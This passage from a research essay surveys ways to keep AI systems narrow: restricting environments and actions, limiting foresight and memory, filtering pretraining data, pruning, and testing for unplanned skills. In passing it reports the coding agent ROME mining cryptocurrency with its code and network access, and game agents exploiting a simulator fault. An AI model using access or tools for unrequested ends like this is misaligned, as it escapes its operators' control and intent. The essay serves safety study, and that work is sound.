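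According to *Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler's reply is that agents are one kind of product that AI services can supply, and progress doesn't depend on them. This answers the claim that only agents can be highly capable, but not the claim about competition. For example, someone who wants a program to make money with almost no supervision may prefer an agent to any collection of services.

Suleyman concedes that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely, and says that companies and governments will have to coordinate to prevent this. Aguirre's answer is also political. In *Keep the Future Human*, he compares the limits he wants to existing ones on nuclear technology and weapons of mass destruction. Both accept that competition favours agents. Training experiments can't show whether rules could hold back that competition, but they can help determine whether a developer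 who wants a narrow system can build one.

### Restricting the environment and the actions

An agent that starts from random weights can't learn a skill that its environment gives it no way to practise. Agents in hide-and-seek learned fewer strategies when Baker and colleagues removed the walls, and AdA never learned to move one object with another, because its training almost never included such situations. Restricting the environment therefore limits what these agents can learn, but only if designers know what the environment allows. OpenAI, for example, did not know that its hide-and-seek simulator made box surfing possible.

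It is easier to predict what an agent might do if it has few actions. The fruit traders in Johanson and colleagues' experiments chose from 18 offers, and a designer could consider all of them. If a language model writes a program of 100 tokens and has 100,000 tokens to choose from, the number of possible programs is

$$100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$$

Almost all the strings an agent could enter as commands are nonsense, but nobody can list all the ones that do something. The coding agent ROME was able to mine cryptocurrency because it could run code and use the network. Removing those abilities would have prevented the mining, but it would also have made ROME much less useful as a programmer. Allowing only a list of approved commands would be a compromise, though the agent would then fail at tasks that need any other command.

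A restricted training environment limits only what a pretrained model practises there. If developers train the model to fill in forms and later connect it to a terminal, it may already be able to use the terminal because of its pretraining. To keep the model narrow, developers therefore have to restrict what it can access for as long as people use it.

### Restricting memory and foresight

A designer might also try to stop agents from gathering information by making them care little about later rewards. The bandit problem with the informative arm shows how shortsighted they would have to be. Over five pulls with discount factor $\gamma$, pulling the informative arm and then the winning arm is worth

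$$0.55 + 5\gamma + 5\gamma^2 + 5\gamma^3 + 5\gamma^4$$

on average, while trying the other arms in turn until one wins is worth

$$1.4 + 1.8\gamma + 2.2\gamma^2 + 2.6\gamma^3 + 3\gamma^4$$

The informative arm is the better choice whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above about 0.22. To make ignoring it the best policy, the designer would have to set $\gamma$ below that, so that a reward lost more than 78% of its value with each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.22$, a reward ten steps away is worth about three ten-millionths of its full value, so the agent would have almost no incentive to fetch a key and walk to an exit.

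A milder restriction is to give an agent no credit for rewards in later episodes, but Rentschler and Roberts's agents still did much better than random play when trained this way. An agent with goals only one step ahead doesn't need a world model, but it may still have one, especially if it started as a pretrained language model.

Removing memory has a more dependable effect, but it also removes skills that developers want. Wijmans and colleagues' blind navigators almost never reached their goal without memory. An agent that can write files may also not need memory inside its network. The players in AgentGarten kept notes from round to round, which served the same purpose.

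The Sokoban agent learned to plan without a built-in planner, so leaving one out is not enough to prevent planning. Giving the agent less computation per move would probably weaken its planning but also reduce the number of puzzles it solves.

### Leaving subjects out of pretraining

Developers can also keep a language model ignorant of a subject by removing text about it before pretraining. In the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a neural network reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Running that network added less than 1% to the computing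 needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to threats but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not affect their general abilities.

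The filtered models' ignorance was also fairly durable. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training on the unwanted subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training, or about 300 million tokens, though this is less than a thousandth of the text used in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a few hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, and note that the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to produce.

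Missing knowledge may not explain the resistance. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the speed at which these models relearn the subject can change greatly even when their knowledge stays the same.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. They could still read and reason about biology, and lacked only the facts. A filtered model with a search engine may therefore be much less narrow than the same model without one.

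Removing all the training data relevant to a skill is also hard. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, either by deleting whole documents or by deleting only the medical words and phrases. After whole documents were deleted, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computing. Deleting only words and phrases reduced its performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing. This version scored near chance on medical exams but also did slightly worse at biology.

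Filtering can also remove too much harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the network O'Brien and colleagues used to review documents caught 98% of hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Shilov and colleagues instead reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. Text on that subject can change only the reserved part, while most other text trains the model with that part switched off. They delete the reserved part after training. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, this removed biology knowledge about as durably as strict filtering did, though learning everything else took 6% more computation.

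*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that made the model worse at the unwanted subject. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Removing knowledge that a model already has is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move that knowledge into removable parts. It reports that when new training on the subject was only kept out of the original parts, those parts still scored 68.4% on a test of hazardous knowledge.

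All these methods need a subject that developers can recognise in text. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that researchers have not established which training content leads to which capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. Exploring, planning and checking one's work are probably closer to tendencies, because text on almost every subject contains examples of them. Filtering is therefore a promising way to keep a model from learning virology, but it is poorly suited to preventing general skills like these.

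### Cutting a broad model down

Another option is to train a broad model and keep only the part needed for one job. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows why the broad model might be needed, describing a task that networks learned only with broader training.

The networks received strings of 64 random digits, each 0 or 1, along with a signal indicating the task. In each of four simple tasks, a network had to determine whether the number of 1s at four particular positions was odd or even. The combined task was to determine this for all sixteen positions together. None of 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it within two billion examples. When Michaud and colleagues mixed in the simple tasks, 27 of 40 learned it, usually within 200 million examples.

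The combined task is hard to learn on its own because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that checks fifteen of the sixteen right positions is still correct only half the time. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen positions out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the simple tasks only has to combine their four answers.

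The Kinetix agent that learned to jump a gap only after training on other puzzles is a similar case. In both cases, a narrow skill required training on other tasks, but those tasks were closely related to it. Michaud and colleagues call their own task contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a large text collection. Their result shows that some specialists need broader training, but not that every specialist has to start as a general-purpose model.

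They then tried to remove skills by pruning, which deletes parts of a network. One network had learned two separate families of tasks, and they tried to keep only one family. After they deleted the neurons that mattered least to that family, a little training could often partly restore the network's skill at the other. The two families shared neurons, to a degree that varied between training runs.

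Michaud and colleagues got a cleaner separation by training the network further on the wanted task with a penalty on its weights. If $L$ is the network's error on that task, they minimised

$$L + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

where each group $g$ contains the weights $\theta_i$ attached to one neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron that does nothing for the wanted task still adds to the penalty, so training shrinks its weights towards zero. After this, they could not restore the unwanted skill, however much or little of the network they pruned.

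They also compared pruning with distillation, which here means training a small model to match a larger one's predictions. To make a small model that predicts Python code, pruning a Llama model with about a billion parameters and retraining it was more efficient than distilling a small model or training one from scratch. After enough retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully. So the original model doesn't seem to have a distinct set of Python neurons that they could keep.

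Michaud and colleagues didn't test what else the pruned language models could do. A smaller model that is good at Python may still write persuasive letters or answer questions about chemistry. The method clearly improves efficiency, but its effect on safety is unknown.

How far developers can prune large models may depend on what makes those models general. If their generality comes from many separate skills, developers should be able to extract the ones they need. Michaud and colleagues note that if it comes from a single general procedure, a narrow model as strong as a broad one may be hard to make. The gaps in KataGo's play and the poor transfer from hide-and-seek fit the first explanation, but those systems were never general, so they are weak evidence about language models.

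### A protein model and a fine-tuned language model

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on proteins alone, rather than adapting a general model. Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and the models learned to fill in amino acids that the researchers had hidden. This objective doesn't include a protein's shape, yet a simple probe could read from the trained models which distant parts of a chain touch when it folds.

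Some of the models were trained without any viral proteins, so the researchers could test how far their skills extended to those proteins. They compared the models' predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory results. As models trained with viral proteins grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196. For models trained without them, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval, 13% to 60%). For other proteins, the two kinds of model improved equally.

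The filtered models had therefore gained some skill with viruses that their training data did not directly teach. This is transfer, but to a subject close to their training, since viral proteins consist of the same amino acids as other proteins and some are closely related to them. Nothing in the training could have taught these models to write an email or run a program.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a general language model to answer customers' questions about refunds. The job is narrower than modelling proteins, but the model may still know how to write programs. Fine-tuning might make it worse at programming, as it made Huan and colleagues' model worse at following instructions, but lower scores don't show that the skill is gone. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research that found fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over existing capabilities, and that a little more training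 can restore those capabilities.

The systems pose different risks:

| System | Most likely unplanned skills | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Protein model trained from scratch | Predictions about kinds of protein left out of training | Misuse within biology; errors on unfamiliar proteins |
| Game player trained from scratch | Unexpected tactics and ways of using faults in the simulator | Blind spots; skilful pursuit of the wrong goal in new levels |
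| Language model fine-tuned for one job | Anything in its earlier training, from programming to persuasion | Misuse outside the job; unrequested actions if it has tools; bad conduct that spreads from a flawed set of examples |

A narrow system can still be dangerous in its own field, and further training can broaden it. Maiwald and colleagues restored the missing viral skill by training the models further on the proteins left out of the original training. Even for the largest model, this took at most about $80 of computing, less than half a percent of what the original training used. But it required the right data and a deliberate decision, whereas a customer might discover a language model's unplanned skill just by asking a different question.

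### Testing for skills nobody planned

For a system trained from scratch, the most informative tests are close to the training task. Developers can leave one category of data out of training and see how well the system handles that category, as Maiwald and colleagues did, or change one feature of a game at a time. They can also run a transfer test on a related task. If the system plays a game, they should search the simulator for faults, because a strategy that depends on a fault can look like a general skill until the fault is fixed.

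These tests would miss most of what a fine-tuned language model can do, because its unplanned skills may be unrelated to its intended task. Developers should test it on a wide range of subjects and compare the results with those of the same model before fine-tuning. They should also test it with any documents and tools it might have when deployed, since O'Brien and colleagues' models appeared to lack knowledge until the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

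One attempt per task is not enough to show that a model lacks a skill. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts still has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row, so after 300 failures we can be fairly confident only that the success rate is below 1%. If people then gave the model such tasks a million times, it could still succeed up to 10,000 times.

Another test is to fine-tune the model briefly on the skill. If the skill appears after a few dozen examples, the model probably had most of it already. If it takes as much training as a model that never encountered the subject, the skill was probably absent. However, the results of Rosati and colleagues suggest that relearning can be slow for reasons other than the skill being absent. Fast relearning is therefore stronger evidence that a model has a hidden skill than slow relearning is that it doesn't.
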